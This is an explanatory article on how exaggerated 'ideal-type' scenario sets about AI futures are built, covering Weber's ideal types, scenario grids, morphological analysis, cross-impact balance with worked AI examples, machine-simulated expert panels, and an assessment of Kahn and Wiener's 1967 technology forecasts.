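# Scenario sets for the future of AI: how exaggerated end states are built and what they can tell us

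## What is an ideal-type scenario set?

An ideal-type scenario set is a group of simplified and deliberately exaggerated descriptions of the future, written together so that readers can compare them. Researchers, governments and popular writers have produced such sets for artificial intelligence. In one description, a single company might own every powerful AI system, while in the next, every household might run its own. The writers usually say that they do not expect either world to arrive in that form, though critics dispute whether anyone can describe a future without predicting something. The method combines two older practices. Scenario writing grew out of American military planning in the 1950s. The "ideal type", in which "ideal" does not mean desirable, is a tool of social science that the German sociologist Max Weber described in 1904.

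### Scenarios, end states and pathways

A scenario describes one possible future to aid thinking or planning. A scenario set is a group of scenarios that all have a value for each feature on a shared list. These features are called dimensions.

A small example about AI can use two dimensions, capability and control. On the first, AI either handles a limited range of office tasks or does nearly all paid work better than people. On the second, either two or three firms own the leading systems or thousands of organisations do. Combining the two dimensions gives four worlds. With high capability and few owners, a handful of firms receive most of the income that people once earned as wages, and governments bargain with them as they would with foreign powers. With high capability and many owners, both the income and the power to do harm are spread more widely. With limited capability and few owners,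 the AI market resembles the one for office software, in which everyone pays a subscription to the same suppliers. With limited capability and many owners, AI is useful everywhere, somewhat like the spreadsheet, and politicians take little interest in it.

Each of these is an end state, a description of how things stand at some future point. A pathway is a sequence of events leading from the present to an end state, and one end state can have many pathways. The world of high capability and few owners might come about because training costs rise until only three companies can pay them, or because a government, after a serious accident, licenses three companies and closes the rest. Anyone who wants to prevent that world needs to know which pathway is under way, and can't tell from the end state alone. Competition law might help against rising costs but would do little about licences that the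 state itself hands out.

This distinction dates from the beginning of the scenario method. Herman Kahn, who developed scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, wrote *The Year 2000* (1967) with Anthony Wiener. In the passage from that book that appears as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, they used "scenario" for "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Goeminne and Mutombo explain in *The Field of Scenarios* that, in this usage, an "image of the future" describes the state of affairs at a given date, whereas a scenario is a future history with its key events, decisions and turning points. By that standard, the four AI worlds above are images, not scenarios.

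Few people now keep to this narrower sense, in which a scenario has to be a story. Bishop and colleagues (2007), in *The Current state of scenario development*, chose not to insist on it, partly because most scenario methods offer very little guidance on writing the story. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions from the literature on scenario planning. The word "event" appeared 17 times and "state" 12 times, so both senses are in use. In *What We Do*, a page by the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting group, the old priority is even reversed. Scenarios there describe a future world, and a "history of the future" is optional. Miles (2016), in *Imagination*, a textbook chapter on foresight, treats the difference as a matter of emphasis, since many scenarios contain some of each. In this broad sense, a scenario can be an end state, a pathway or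 a mixture of the two. Ideal-type sets focus mainly on end states.

### Weber's ideal type

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) ranks Weber (1864–1920) with Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim as an architect of modern social science. He set out the ideal type in an essay on objectivity, *Die "Objektivität" sozialwissenschaftlicher und sozialpolitischer Erkenntnis* (1904). He presented it as a method economists already used when they described a market with free competition and strictly rational buyers and sellers, though no one has ever seen such a market. Halas (2016), in *Weber's Ideal Types and Idealization*, quotes lecture notes in which Weber says that economists ignore every motive that is not economic and then credit people with qualities that real people lack or have only imperfectly.

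Weber defined an ideal type as the product of "the one-sided accentuation of one or more points of view" and the joining of many scattered features into one consistent picture. *How are Social-Scientific Concepts Formed?* (Drysdale, 1996) reconstructs this as two operations, abstraction and synthesis. In abstraction, the researcher selects a few traits of the thing under study and exaggerates them. The choice of traits depends on what matters to the researcher and to people of the researcher's time. In synthesis, the researcher combines the traits into a consistent whole. The traits have to occur somewhere in reality, or their combination has to be at least "objectively possible". The finished picture is still a fiction, and Weber called it a utopia, in the sense of a thing that exists nowhere. He also remarked that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions, so "ideal" does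 not imply approval.

Bureaucracy is the best-known example. In Weber's pure bureaucracy, officials get their posts through training and competence, draw a fixed salary, answer to a superior in a strict hierarchy, keep written files, and apply general rules regardless of whom they are dealing with. No government office has ever fully met this description. Suppose that most of the staff in a town tax office passed an examination but the director's cousin did not, and that inspectors quietly waive penalties for the oldest families. Comparing the office with the pure type makes it easy to see that these two departures need explaining.

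Weber distinguished three pure grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: legal authority rests on belief in enacted rules, traditional authority on custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to an exceptional person. Bureaucracy is the purest form of legal authority. The tax office is mostly legal but partly traditional, and Weber expected such mixtures. In a passage that Halas quotes, he observed that the same historical phenomenon may be feudal in one aspect, patrimonial in another (run as a ruler's household property), and bureaucratic or charismatic in others. The types therefore work as yardsticks, and we can measure a real case against each of them instead of assigning it to only one.

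An ideal type can be most valuable when reality does not match it. Weber imagined a society organised on strict handicraft principles. One might theorise that only ground rent could build up capital there. A historian could then construct a pure account of how such a society would turn capitalist, given limited land and a growing population. If the real Middle Ages took a different course, and the construct was sound, the historian would have learned that medieval society was not purely a handicraft society and could look for what else it contained. The example also shows that Weber's ideal types could be pathways as well as static pictures.

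Drysdale reads Weber's ideal type as a concept, like a word, that makes no claim by itself. The word "bureaucracy" can be apt or clumsy, but only a judgement built from concepts, such as "this office is becoming more bureaucratic", can be true or false. Thomas Burger, by contrast, held that a concept in Weber's theory amounts to a set of judgements about facts. Drysdale replied that Burger could not point to a single sentence in which Weber says so. This disagreement matters for scenario sets because, if Drysdale is right, a person can describe a world in which one firm owns all AI without asserting anything about the real one. On Burger's view, the description already includes such assertions.

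### When the type describes a future

Some authors have deliberately applied the method to the future. The American writer Peter Frase, for example, used Weber's term for the four worlds in his book *Four Futures* (2016). The tax office and the Middle Ages existed, so researchers could compare an ideal type with them and explain the deviations, but there is no AI economy of 2045 to compare with Frase's four worlds.

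Part of Weber's method survives this. Halas distinguishes between the expository function of ideal types, which is to give people unambiguous terms, and their heuristic function, which is to guide the search for causes. The expository function remains largely intact, since two people who disagree about AI can at least establish that one fears concentrated control and the other fears dispersed control. The heuristic function is weaker. Researchers who apply a poor ideal type of bureaucracy to actual offices find within a few years that it doesn't help classify them, whereas a poor end state for 2045 could stay in use for two decades before anyone had comparable grounds for dropping it.

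Analysts can still compare the present with an ideal type. They can assess how close today's AI industry is to the world of few owners, repeat the assessment a year later, and report whether the industry has moved closer or further away. Movement towards a type is weak evidence that the industry will reach it, but the exaggeration in the type makes it easy to assume that it will. Weber warned of a similar mistake, in which historians arrange their types in a series and then take the series for a law of development.

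Kahn and Wiener offered a different remedy. They wrote that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where actual examples are scarce. They also thought that writing one forces the analyst to face details that are easy to miss in an abstract discussion. This seems right, and someone who tries to write out a day in the world of few owners may well find that the parts do not fit together. But the author of an invented case has also chosen what to exaggerate in it, so the case cannot contradict the author's views in all the ways that an archive can contradict a historian's.

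### Four descriptions of the same world

A forecast, an exploratory scenario, a desired future and an ideal type may all concern the same subject and can look almost identical. They commit the writer to different things, and the differences are clearest in what would count as an objection to each.

| Kind of description | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Three firms will probably own most AI computing power by 2040. | A different outcome in 2040 or, for a forecaster who gives many probabilities, a poor record across all of them |
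| Exploratory scenario | If training costs keep rising, smaller firms could drop out until three remain. | Steps that do not follow from one another, or a starting condition that could not arise |
| Desired future | By 2040 no firm should own more than a tenth of AI computing power. | Good reasons for wanting something else, or the lack of any way to get there |
| Ideal type | One firm owns all AI computing power and everyone else rents it. | Traits that contradict each other, or a picture that helps nobody to describe real arrangements |

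Writers as well as readers confuse ideal types with ideals. Weber saw historians do this with the "essence" of Christianity, which they first used as a tool for comparison and later used to state what they valued in the religion. The same mistake is easy to make with a set of AI scenarios when one of its worlds is much more pleasant than the others.

Even Kahn and Wiener slid towards forecasting. They insisted that the scenario, a sequence of events, was not a predictive device. Yet in their contribution to *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, they extrapolated current trends into a "surprise-free" projection, one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. They then described a "standard world" and several "canonical variations" consistent with that projection, and presented these as the likely worlds of the future. A modern reader could easily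 mistake this set of worlds for ideal types, which are chosen for their purity, but Kahn and Wiener chose their standard world because it was unsurprising.

### Ideal types in the typology of scenarios

The classification that researchers most often reach for comes from Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, who start from what the user of a scenario wants to know. Predictive studies answer the question of what will happen, explorative studies what can happen, and normative studies how someone can reach a given target. Each category contains two types, which Goeminne and Mutombo set out in detail:

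- Predictive: forecasts assume that the most likely development unfolds, and what-if scenarios follow the consequences of some specified event in the near future.
- Explorative: external scenarios deal with factors outside the user's control, and strategic scenarios with the possible results of the user's own decisions.
- Normative: preserving scenarios reach the target by adjusting present arrangements, and transforming scenarios are for cases where those arrangements block the way.

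An ideal-type set seems to fit best among the explorative studies, which also have long time horizons and describe futures that differ in structure. But explorative studies describe what can happen, and an ideal type may describe something that can't. Perhaps no economy could ever have literally one owner of all computing power, but that would not make the type any worse. The French futurists Michel Godet and Fabrice Roubelat, whose scheme Goeminne and Mutombo also describe, distinguish possible scenarios, meaning everything people can imagine, from realisable ones, which remain once constraints are considered. Most scenario methods concentrate on realisable or desirable futures, and an ideal type may be neither.

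Plausibility causes the same difficulty. Spaniol and Rowland conclude from their 77 definitions that a scenario should be plausible, and add that an implausible one stops working as a planning device. Their material came mainly from one school of scenario planning, Intuitive Logics, which measures rigour by plausibility, so the rule may hold for that school more than for scenarios in general. Kahn and Wiener called plausibility a great virtue but warned analysts not to limit themselves to plausible scenarios, because events that most observers would have found implausible keep happening.

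The normative category fits in form. Its best-known technique, backcasting, begins with an end state and works backwards to the present. Kahn went further in Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, where the chosen future may be one to avoid, and may be as unlikely as world government or total arms control. The analyst compares it with the current situation, and Kahn defended the distortion on the ground that it focuses discussion on something unlikely but important. That is very close to Weber's yardstick. But the normative studies of Börjeson and colleagues need a target, and a set of four exaggerated worlds does not usually contain one. (The label has its own problems. Miles calls it misleading, since every scenario is full of normative content, down to the choice of which "what if" to ask.)

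Ideal types probably fit poorly into Börjeson and colleagues' typology because it classifies studies by the question a user asks about the future, whereas "ideal type" describes how a scenario was built. The same four AI worlds could serve a forecaster who wants to know which of them current trends are approaching, a ministry that wants to know what it might face, or a campaigner who picks one and works out how to get there. Goeminne and Mutombo accept that most actual scenarios are hybrids, and suggest placing each one by how predictive, explorative and normative it is. An ideal type that nobody had yet used would score close to zero on all three.

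## How are dimensions turned into a handful of end states?

Teams that build scenario sets mostly follow the same steps. They choose dimensions, define a few values for each, combine the values, discard inconsistent combinations, and write up a handful of the rest. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, found roughly this sequence in techniques that otherwise have little in common. Some sets skip the combining and start from archetypes, which are general kinds of future such as growth or collapse. A few dimensions can give thousands of combinations, but a workshop usually ends with three to five scenarios, so the team leaves out nearly every future it could have described.

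### The two-by-two grid

The four AI worlds described earlier, with high or limited capability and few or many owners, form a grid. A grid is the simplest way to take all these steps at once. A team picks the two driving forces that seem most important and most uncertain, gives each two opposite values, and writes a story for each of the four cells. Pierre Wack created the technique at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz of the consultancy Global Business Network popularised it in 1991. According to *The Current state of scenario development*, the technique became so dominant that most practitioners do not know of the two dozen or so alternatives.

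A grid of four worlds fits on one page and is easy to remember, but it has room for only two dimensions. Describing each world still involves assumptions about the others. In the AI grid, the world of high capability and few owners had a handful of firms receiving the income that people once earned as wages. That description assumes widespread job loss, although jobs were not on the list of dimensions. The grid has no cell for the possibility that AI can do nearly all paid work better than people while most people stay employed, perhaps because the law requires a human doctor or because customers prefer one.

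Six two-valued dimensions give 64 combinations, but a two-by-two grid shows only four of them. The author sets the remaining four dimensions to whatever seems to fit each cell, which excludes the other 60 combinations without an argument against them. Adding axes restores the omitted combinations, but then there are too many to write up, and the team needs a defensible way to reduce their number.

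### Zwicky's box

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a method that left nothing out at the start. From the 1940s until his death in 1974, he promoted what he called the morphological approach (morphology is the study of form). He used it to classify astronomical objects, develop jet and rocket engines, and think about the law of space travel.

The main advocate of the method since then has been Tom Ritchey, who has directed more than 100 computer-aided projects with it since 1995, many for Swedish government agencies. His *General Morphological Analysis* (2002) introduces the "Zwicky box" using a simple example with five colours, five textures and three sizes. The box has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 cells, each holding one complete combination, such as red, rough and large. Nobody can draw a box with more than three dimensions, so analysts write each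 dimension as a column of values and mark one value per column to show a combination.

Ritchey's real example is the Swedish bomb shelter programme, whose usefulness and cost came into question after the Cold War. Six of the study's dimensions, including which places should get shelters first and what principle the policy should follow, gave 2,304 combinations. The full study had ten dimensions and more than 500,000 combinations. A group can pick a few dozen realistic policies from such a table by hand, but cannot examine every combination.

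Zwicky's solution was to look for contradictions between pairs of values. For example, a policy of building shelters only in the largest cities contradicts a promise that everyone in Sweden gets shelter of the same quality. Once a group agrees on this, it can strike out every combination that contains both. Ritchey calls this step cross-consistency assessment.

Checking pairs of values takes far fewer checks than examining every combination. With n dimensions of k values each, there are kⁿ combinations. There are n(n−1)/2 ways to choose two dimensions and k² ways to pair their values, so there are only n(n−1)/2 × k² pairs to check. Six dimensions with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations but 15 × 25 = 375 pairs. A seventh dimension multiplies the combinations by five, to 78,125, but adds only 150 pairs. In the six-dimension case, excluding one pair, rightly or wrongly, removes 5⁴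 = 625 combinations, because the other four dimensions can take any value.

Checking values in pairs will miss a contradiction that involves three of them, so someone has to read each combination as a whole. For example, an AI future might be one in which nobody earns a wage, the state taxes only wages, and every citizen receives a generous public income. Any two of these can coexist, but with all three there is nothing to fund the public income.

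### Slow progress, no jobs

A small AI example shows what an exclusion involves. It has three dimensions with two values each: by 2045, AI progress is slow or fast, people keep their jobs or AI replaces their labour, and few or many organisations own the leading systems. That gives 2³ = 8 combinations and 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of values from different dimensions.

With two-valued dimensions, the pair check takes less work than reading every combination only if there are at least six dimensions. A team with 32 combinations, like the British officials who cut theirs to five AI scenarios, could simply read them all. Even then, the pair check has the advantage of making people state what they object to.

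If a panel goes through the twelve pairs and objects only to slow progress with labour replaced, two combinations disappear, one with few owners and one with many, and six remain. The pair may be impossible, or the panel may only think it unlikely.

Whether slow progress can be combined with AI replacing most labour depends on what "slow progress" means. If it means that AI still cannot do most jobs in 2045, the combination is contradictory. If it means that AI improves only a little each year, the combination is possible, because small improvements can add up over two decades, or employers might take twenty years to make full use of systems that already exist. The panel may still doubt that this will happen by 2045, and may be right, but if it excludes the combination for that reason, it is removing a quarter of the possible worlds based on a forecast.

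*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) distinguishes three grounds for excluding a pair. Formal contradictions, like the one in the shelter study, follow from the meaning of the terms. Empirical incompatibilities depend on what we know about the world, for example that nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. Normative exclusions concern what people ought to do. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it, though it was feasible. Ritchey wants groups to settle what is possible before they discuss what is desirable, and to write down the reason for each judgement.

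The empirical category is the problem for a scenario set that claims not to predict, because it covers relationships that are "impossible or highly improbable". Formal contradictions usually make up only a small share of exclusions, so most of the reduction in a typical study comes from judgements about fact or value.

Scenario builders can easily slide from removing impossible combinations to removing unlikely ones. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used morphological analysis to describe the Earth a thousand years from now, as a guide for astronomers who look for signs of technology on other planets. They combined two kinds of economy (scarcity or none), four kinds of rule (by one, few, all or none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed), added a separate table for technology, and arrived at ten scenarios. They first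 describe the combinations to remove as "logically impossible or paradoxical", but a few lines later as "self-contradictory, impossible, or unlikely". Removing unlikely combinations requires a judgement of likelihood, even if, as they say, none of the ten scenarios they kept represents one.

Ritchey's own practice partly solves this problem. Zwicky worked by hand and marked each pair as possible or not. Ritchey, using software, adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched, so a panel can flag the pairing of slow progress with replaced labour without discarding it. This seems better for ideal types, which don't have to be likely.

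In most of Ritchey's models, between 1 and 10 per cent of combinations survive, but models of the distant future often keep far more, since developments decades away are hard to exclude with any confidence. A long-range AI set that loses nearly all its combinations at this step should therefore raise suspicion. One common cause is that newcomers to the technique tend to find an objection in every pair of dimensions, including pairs that affect each other only through a third, and so count the same constraint twice.

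### Cross-impact balance

A pair check shows only whether two values can coexist, so it cannot represent the view that fast progress makes replacement more likely without guaranteeing it. Cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Hayward introduced in 1968, can represent this view because experts judge how much each development helps or hinders each of the others. Critics objected that these judgements were too imprecise for the complicated calculations that followed. In 2001 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance, a simpler version that needs only addition and comparison.

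Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure. Experts score the influence of every value on every value of the other dimensions, usually from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes). Direction matters here, so the effect of progress on jobs and the effect of jobs on progress get separate scores. To test a combination, the analyst takes the rows that belong to its values and adds up each column. The combination is consistent if, in every dimension, the value it contains has the highest total or ties for it. As a formula:

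Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every dimension j and every value l of that dimension

Here zᵢ is the combination's value on dimension i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for that value's influence on value l of dimension j. A dimension normally has no influence on itself. Weimer-Jehle also recommends that the scores for one value's influence on the rival values of another dimension sum to zero, since support for one counts against the others.

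In Weimer-Jehle's demonstration, five people influence one another's opinions of a statement, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations, only two are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, which someone who considered only that pair would have no reason to expect, because neither directly influences the other.

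The same procedure works for the three AI dimensions. The scores below come from an imaginary panel that believes that fast progress displaces workers, that only rich owners can pay for the largest training runs, and that mass replacement concentrates income but also provokes some resistance to further progress. The bottom row gives the column totals for one combination: fast progress, jobs kept and few owners.

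| Influence of | on slow progress | on fast progress | on jobs kept | on labour replaced | on few owners | on many owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | – | – | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Fast progress | – | – | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Jobs kept | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Labour replaced | +1 | −1 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Few owners | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| Many owners | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
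| **Total for fast, kept, few** | −2 | +2 | −3 | +3 | +1 | −1 |

Fast progress has a higher total than slow progress, and few owners a higher total than many. On jobs, however, "labour replaced" gets +3 and "jobs kept" gets −3, so the combination fails. Yet it passed the pair check, because fast progress can coexist with employment, few owners can coexist with employment, and fast progress can coexist with few owners. The two methods disagree about this world, and about three others:

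| Combination | Pair check | Impact balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, replaced, few | Keeps | Consistent |
| Fast, replaced, many | Keeps | Fails on progress and control |
| Fast, kept, few | Keeps | Fails on jobs |
| Fast, kept, many | Keeps | Fails on all three |
| Slow, kept, few | Keeps | Fails on progress and control |
| Slow, kept, many | Keeps | Consistent |
| Slow, replaced, few | Removes | Fails on progress and jobs |
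| Slow, replaced, many | Removes | Fails on jobs and control |

An inconsistent result means that a world is unstable, not that it is impossible. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify possible *stable* futures. The rejected world of fast progress, jobs kept and few owners looks a good deal like 2026, but on the panel's scores it will not last, because the pressures in it push towards replacement.

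Weimer-Jehle has a procedure for following such pressures. The analyst switches every dimension that fails to its highest-scoring value, recalculates, and repeats until nothing changes or the combinations begin to cycle. In the AI example, one switch is enough, changing "jobs kept" to "labour replaced" in the world of fast progress and few owners. In the example of the five acquaintances, one starting point needed five rounds. The rounds don't necessarily show the order in which events would happen, because Weimer-Jehle gives four different rules for the switching. All four lead to the same consistent combinations, but they can pass through different ones on the way.

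The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction, because an excluded pair rules out a world outright, whereas other influences can outweigh a negative score. Suppose the panel decides that mass replacement would provoke a public revolt against further AI development, and raises its effect on slow progress from +1 to +3. It also decides that a few dominant owners would push automation very hard, and raises their effect on replacement from +1 to +3, with matching reductions for the rival values. The world of slow progress, labour replaced and few owners is then consistent, with a total of +1 for each of its three values. The story also makes sense, because firms could automate most work, voters could react, and progress could slow to a crawl by 2045. The pair check had excluded this world on the assumption that slow progress would have to come first. With the new scores, the world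 of fast progress, labour replaced and few owners is no longer consistent.

Two changed opinions were enough to replace one end state with another. In a real study the experts give many more scores, 750 for six dimensions with five values each, and nobody can foresee how each one will affect the result. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, accepts that the method is limited to studying people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. A further difficulty for an ideal-type set is that a world that is unstable in 2045 may still be worth describing, especially if people would have to live in it for ten years. Impact balance is probably more useful for identifying the pressures an end state would face than for deciding which end states to keep.

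### Picking a few that differ

Removing the inconsistent combinations may still leave too many, and several may be nearly identical. *Improving scenariotechnique by a semiautomatized consistency assessment* describes an attempt to have neural networks do part of the pair checking. In its method, algorithms select raw scenarios for consistency, difference and stability, and the team ends up with three to five. The simplest way to measure the difference between two combinations is to count the dimensions on which their values differ.

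In the AI example, fast progress, labour replaced and few owners differs from slow progress, jobs kept and many owners on all three dimensions, so their distance is 3. A team that wants a varied set can look for the worlds whose smallest distance from one another is as large as possible. With all eight combinations available, it could choose four worlds of which any two differ on at least two dimensions. With slow progress and replaced labour excluded, it can find only three, and there are two equally good ways to choose them:

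- fast, replaced, few; fast, kept, many; slow, kept, few
- fast, replaced, many; fast, kept, few; slow, kept, many

Readers would learn from one set that full automation comes with concentrated ownership, and from the other that it comes with dispersed ownership. The distance measure doesn't favor either set, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds and should state those grounds.

Impact balance already spreads a set out somewhat, because two consistent combinations can differ on a single dimension only if their values for that dimension tie. All the influences on that dimension come from the others, which are the same in both combinations, so each value's total is also the same in both.

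When the values have an order, the method of choosing scenarios can favour extremes. Suppose ownership runs from 1 (a single owner) to 5 (thousands), and the team measures distance in steps along this scale. The most distant pair is then 1 and 5. If the team wants four scenarios and maximises the sum of the distances between them, the best choice is two at each end and none in the middle, which gives a total of 16, compared with 14 for scenarios at 1, 2, 4 and 5. Maximising the smallest distance instead selects some intermediate values. Counting only how many dimensions differ doesn't favour the ends, because 1 and 2 are then as different as 1 and 5.

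A set can therefore be full of exaggerated worlds for a reason that has little to do with Weber. Weber's researcher exaggerates the traits that matter to the inquiry, whereas a distance measure pushes every dimension to its ends, including those nobody cares much about, and drops the middling futures that many people may expect. This is defensible if the purpose is to mark the outer limits of a discussion, but less so if readers take four extremes for a fair sample of what could happen.

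Pair checks then remove some extreme combinations more than others. Ritchey observed that when two dimensions are both ordered scales, the excluded pairs tend to be those that combine a high value on one with a low value on the other. In the rescue study, for example, a full preparedness plan did not go with only basic training. The extreme worlds that survive are mostly those in which everything is high or everything is low. Weimer-Jehle treats "bipolar" results, which fall into two opposite camps, as a standard problem in practice. The first AI matrix above produced this kind of result, with worlds that were either fast, replaced and few or slow, kept and many. When people find only a utopia and its opposite in a set, that may be an effect of the pair checks.

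The remaining step is to write the scenario. A consistent combination provides only one value per dimension, so the writer still has to explain how those values all came about. The panel's recorded reasons for its scores can supply causes and motives, but values that pass every check may still make an awkward story.

### Handing the steps to machines

All this takes a lot of expert time, which limits how many dimensions a small project can include. Researchers have responded by asking more people for judgements and, more recently, by replacing the people. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* takes the first approach, combining impact balance with crowdsourced judgements so that a study depends less on a few specialists.

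Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The panel covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the experts to argue, to avoid agreeing too quickly and to note dissent before settling on one answer. The experts chose 15 dimensions with three values each, which makes more than 14 million combinations. They also scored the influences between the dimensions and graded their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

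Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations from 2025 to 2050 in five-year periods. In each run they drew the scores at random around the panel's figures, with a wider spread for later years and where confidence was low, and added random shocks. This produced many pathways, each a sequence of combinations, which they narrowed to four. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as "Industry" and "Civil Society", chose one of the four as the best compromise. In that pathway Germany reaches emissions in line with net zero, hydrogen plays a limited part, and climate policy becomes strict only in 2045.

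The procedure ran without human intervention and left more than 250,000 words of transcript, so anyone can look up the reasons for a given score. Few human workshops keep such a record. But the results don't include a human panel's scores for the same matrix, which would be the obvious test. One model also played all five experts, so they share everything it learned in training and may disagree less deeply than they appear to. (Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts instead.) Some of the dramatic turns in the chosen pathway are due to chance. Climate policy tightens in 2045, and public acceptance falls soon afterwards, because of random transitions that the panel had allowed for those two dimensions. Ross and Ross warn that consistency in the impact-balance sense does not guarantee a coherent story.

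A quite different approach comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program of the same name that searches without a goal. The program starts from the present situation and a list of possible events, each with its conditions and effects. It looks for every end state reachable within a fixed number of events and returns one pathway to each. End states count as different when they differ on the dimensions the analyst has named as drivers.

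The program also turns the usual criteria for a good scenario into formal rules, which Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate with a simplified version of Shell's planning before the 1973 oil crisis. In a sequence that passes, war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil cartel imposes an embargo. The sequence fails if the cartel then splits while the embargo stays in force, since a divided cartel cannot keep up an embargo. It also fails if it stops after the resupply, because nobody's ability to buy oil, which was Shell's concern, has changed yet. Actors must have a motive, so an embargo that served no aim of the cartel, directly or indirectly, would not count as plausible. The final state must also differ from what the organisation already expects.

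Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on past events. For armed conflict, they used six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair could be at war or at peace, giving 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. They set the starting relationships from a database of news events as of 1 January 2021 and allowed at most five events per pathway. The program returned eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 pairs went to war. Three wars did break out among these countries by the start of 2026, and each is the end state of one of the scenarios. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about once in 45 draws, so the program did better than chance. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because an informed observer in 2021 would not have picked pairs at random either, and the researchers published their rules for conflict in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened.

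Their second test concerned shipping routes and a manufacturer's stock of parts, again from January 2021. Each route's set held three outcomes, such as the route closing, shipping lines diverting, or both. The Suez Canal set included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. If a route can only close or be diverted from, three outcomes cover every departure from normal, and a set containing all three is almost certain to include any disruption that occurs. The set did not include the production stops of January 2024, which a manufacturer would probably have most wanted to know about.

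## How were such sets used to forecast technology before the current AI debate?

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) described a "standard world" and eight "canonical variations" on it. These were based on a surprise-free projection that extended thirteen long-term trends, including the growth of scientific knowledge, wealth, cities and the capacity for mass destruction. The variations differed from the standard world in their international politics. Two were more integrated, three more inward-looking and three in greater disarray. The book also listed 100 technical innovations to expect by the end of the century, and only this list gave later readers much to check.

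A surprise-free projection holds only if nothing surprising happens, and readers tend to forget that condition. In a discussion that *Daedalus* printed in the same issue as Kahn and Wiener's article, Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 projection of 165 million Americans by 1990. The population was already 190 million in 1965. The man in charge of the work had warned that the figure assumed the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, but by Revelle's account everybody accepted the figure and ignored the warning.

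The list of innovations had no such condition. Kahn and Wiener wrote that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all 100 areas. They expected most people to regard the first 25 as progress. The next 25 were controversial because, for example, they threatened privacy or might spread nuclear weapons. They included the last 50 partly to show how easy it was to produce such a long list. The entries range from business computers and personal pagers ("perhaps even two-way pocket phones") to programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

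### Marking the list

Richard Albright, a technology forecaster, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list after the century ended. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each expert independently graded every item from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet") and 4 ("Oops") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of the items passed. This rule was strict, since an item failed if seven judges said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet".

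Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, sorted the items into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80 per cent were correct. In each of the other eight, the figure was about half or less:

- infrastructure and transportation
- health and humans
- materials
- defense
- aerospace
- biotechnology and agriculture
- environment
- lifestyle

On a quick reading, somewhat under a fifth of the list concerns computers or communication. If that is right, little more than a third of the remaining items came true.

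The four best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and a cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because the trends behind them, rising capabilities and falling costs, were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) offers some support, finding that quantitative methods and shorter horizons made technology forecasts more accurate. But the computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right. Nobody asked experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed, so, as Muehlhauser points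 out, there is no baseline for telling bold forecasts from obvious ones.

The overall score looks roughly normal for forecasts of this kind. Albright's result seemed low to Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, so he scored the list himself. He found that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a problem for scenario sets because they are mostly about effects.

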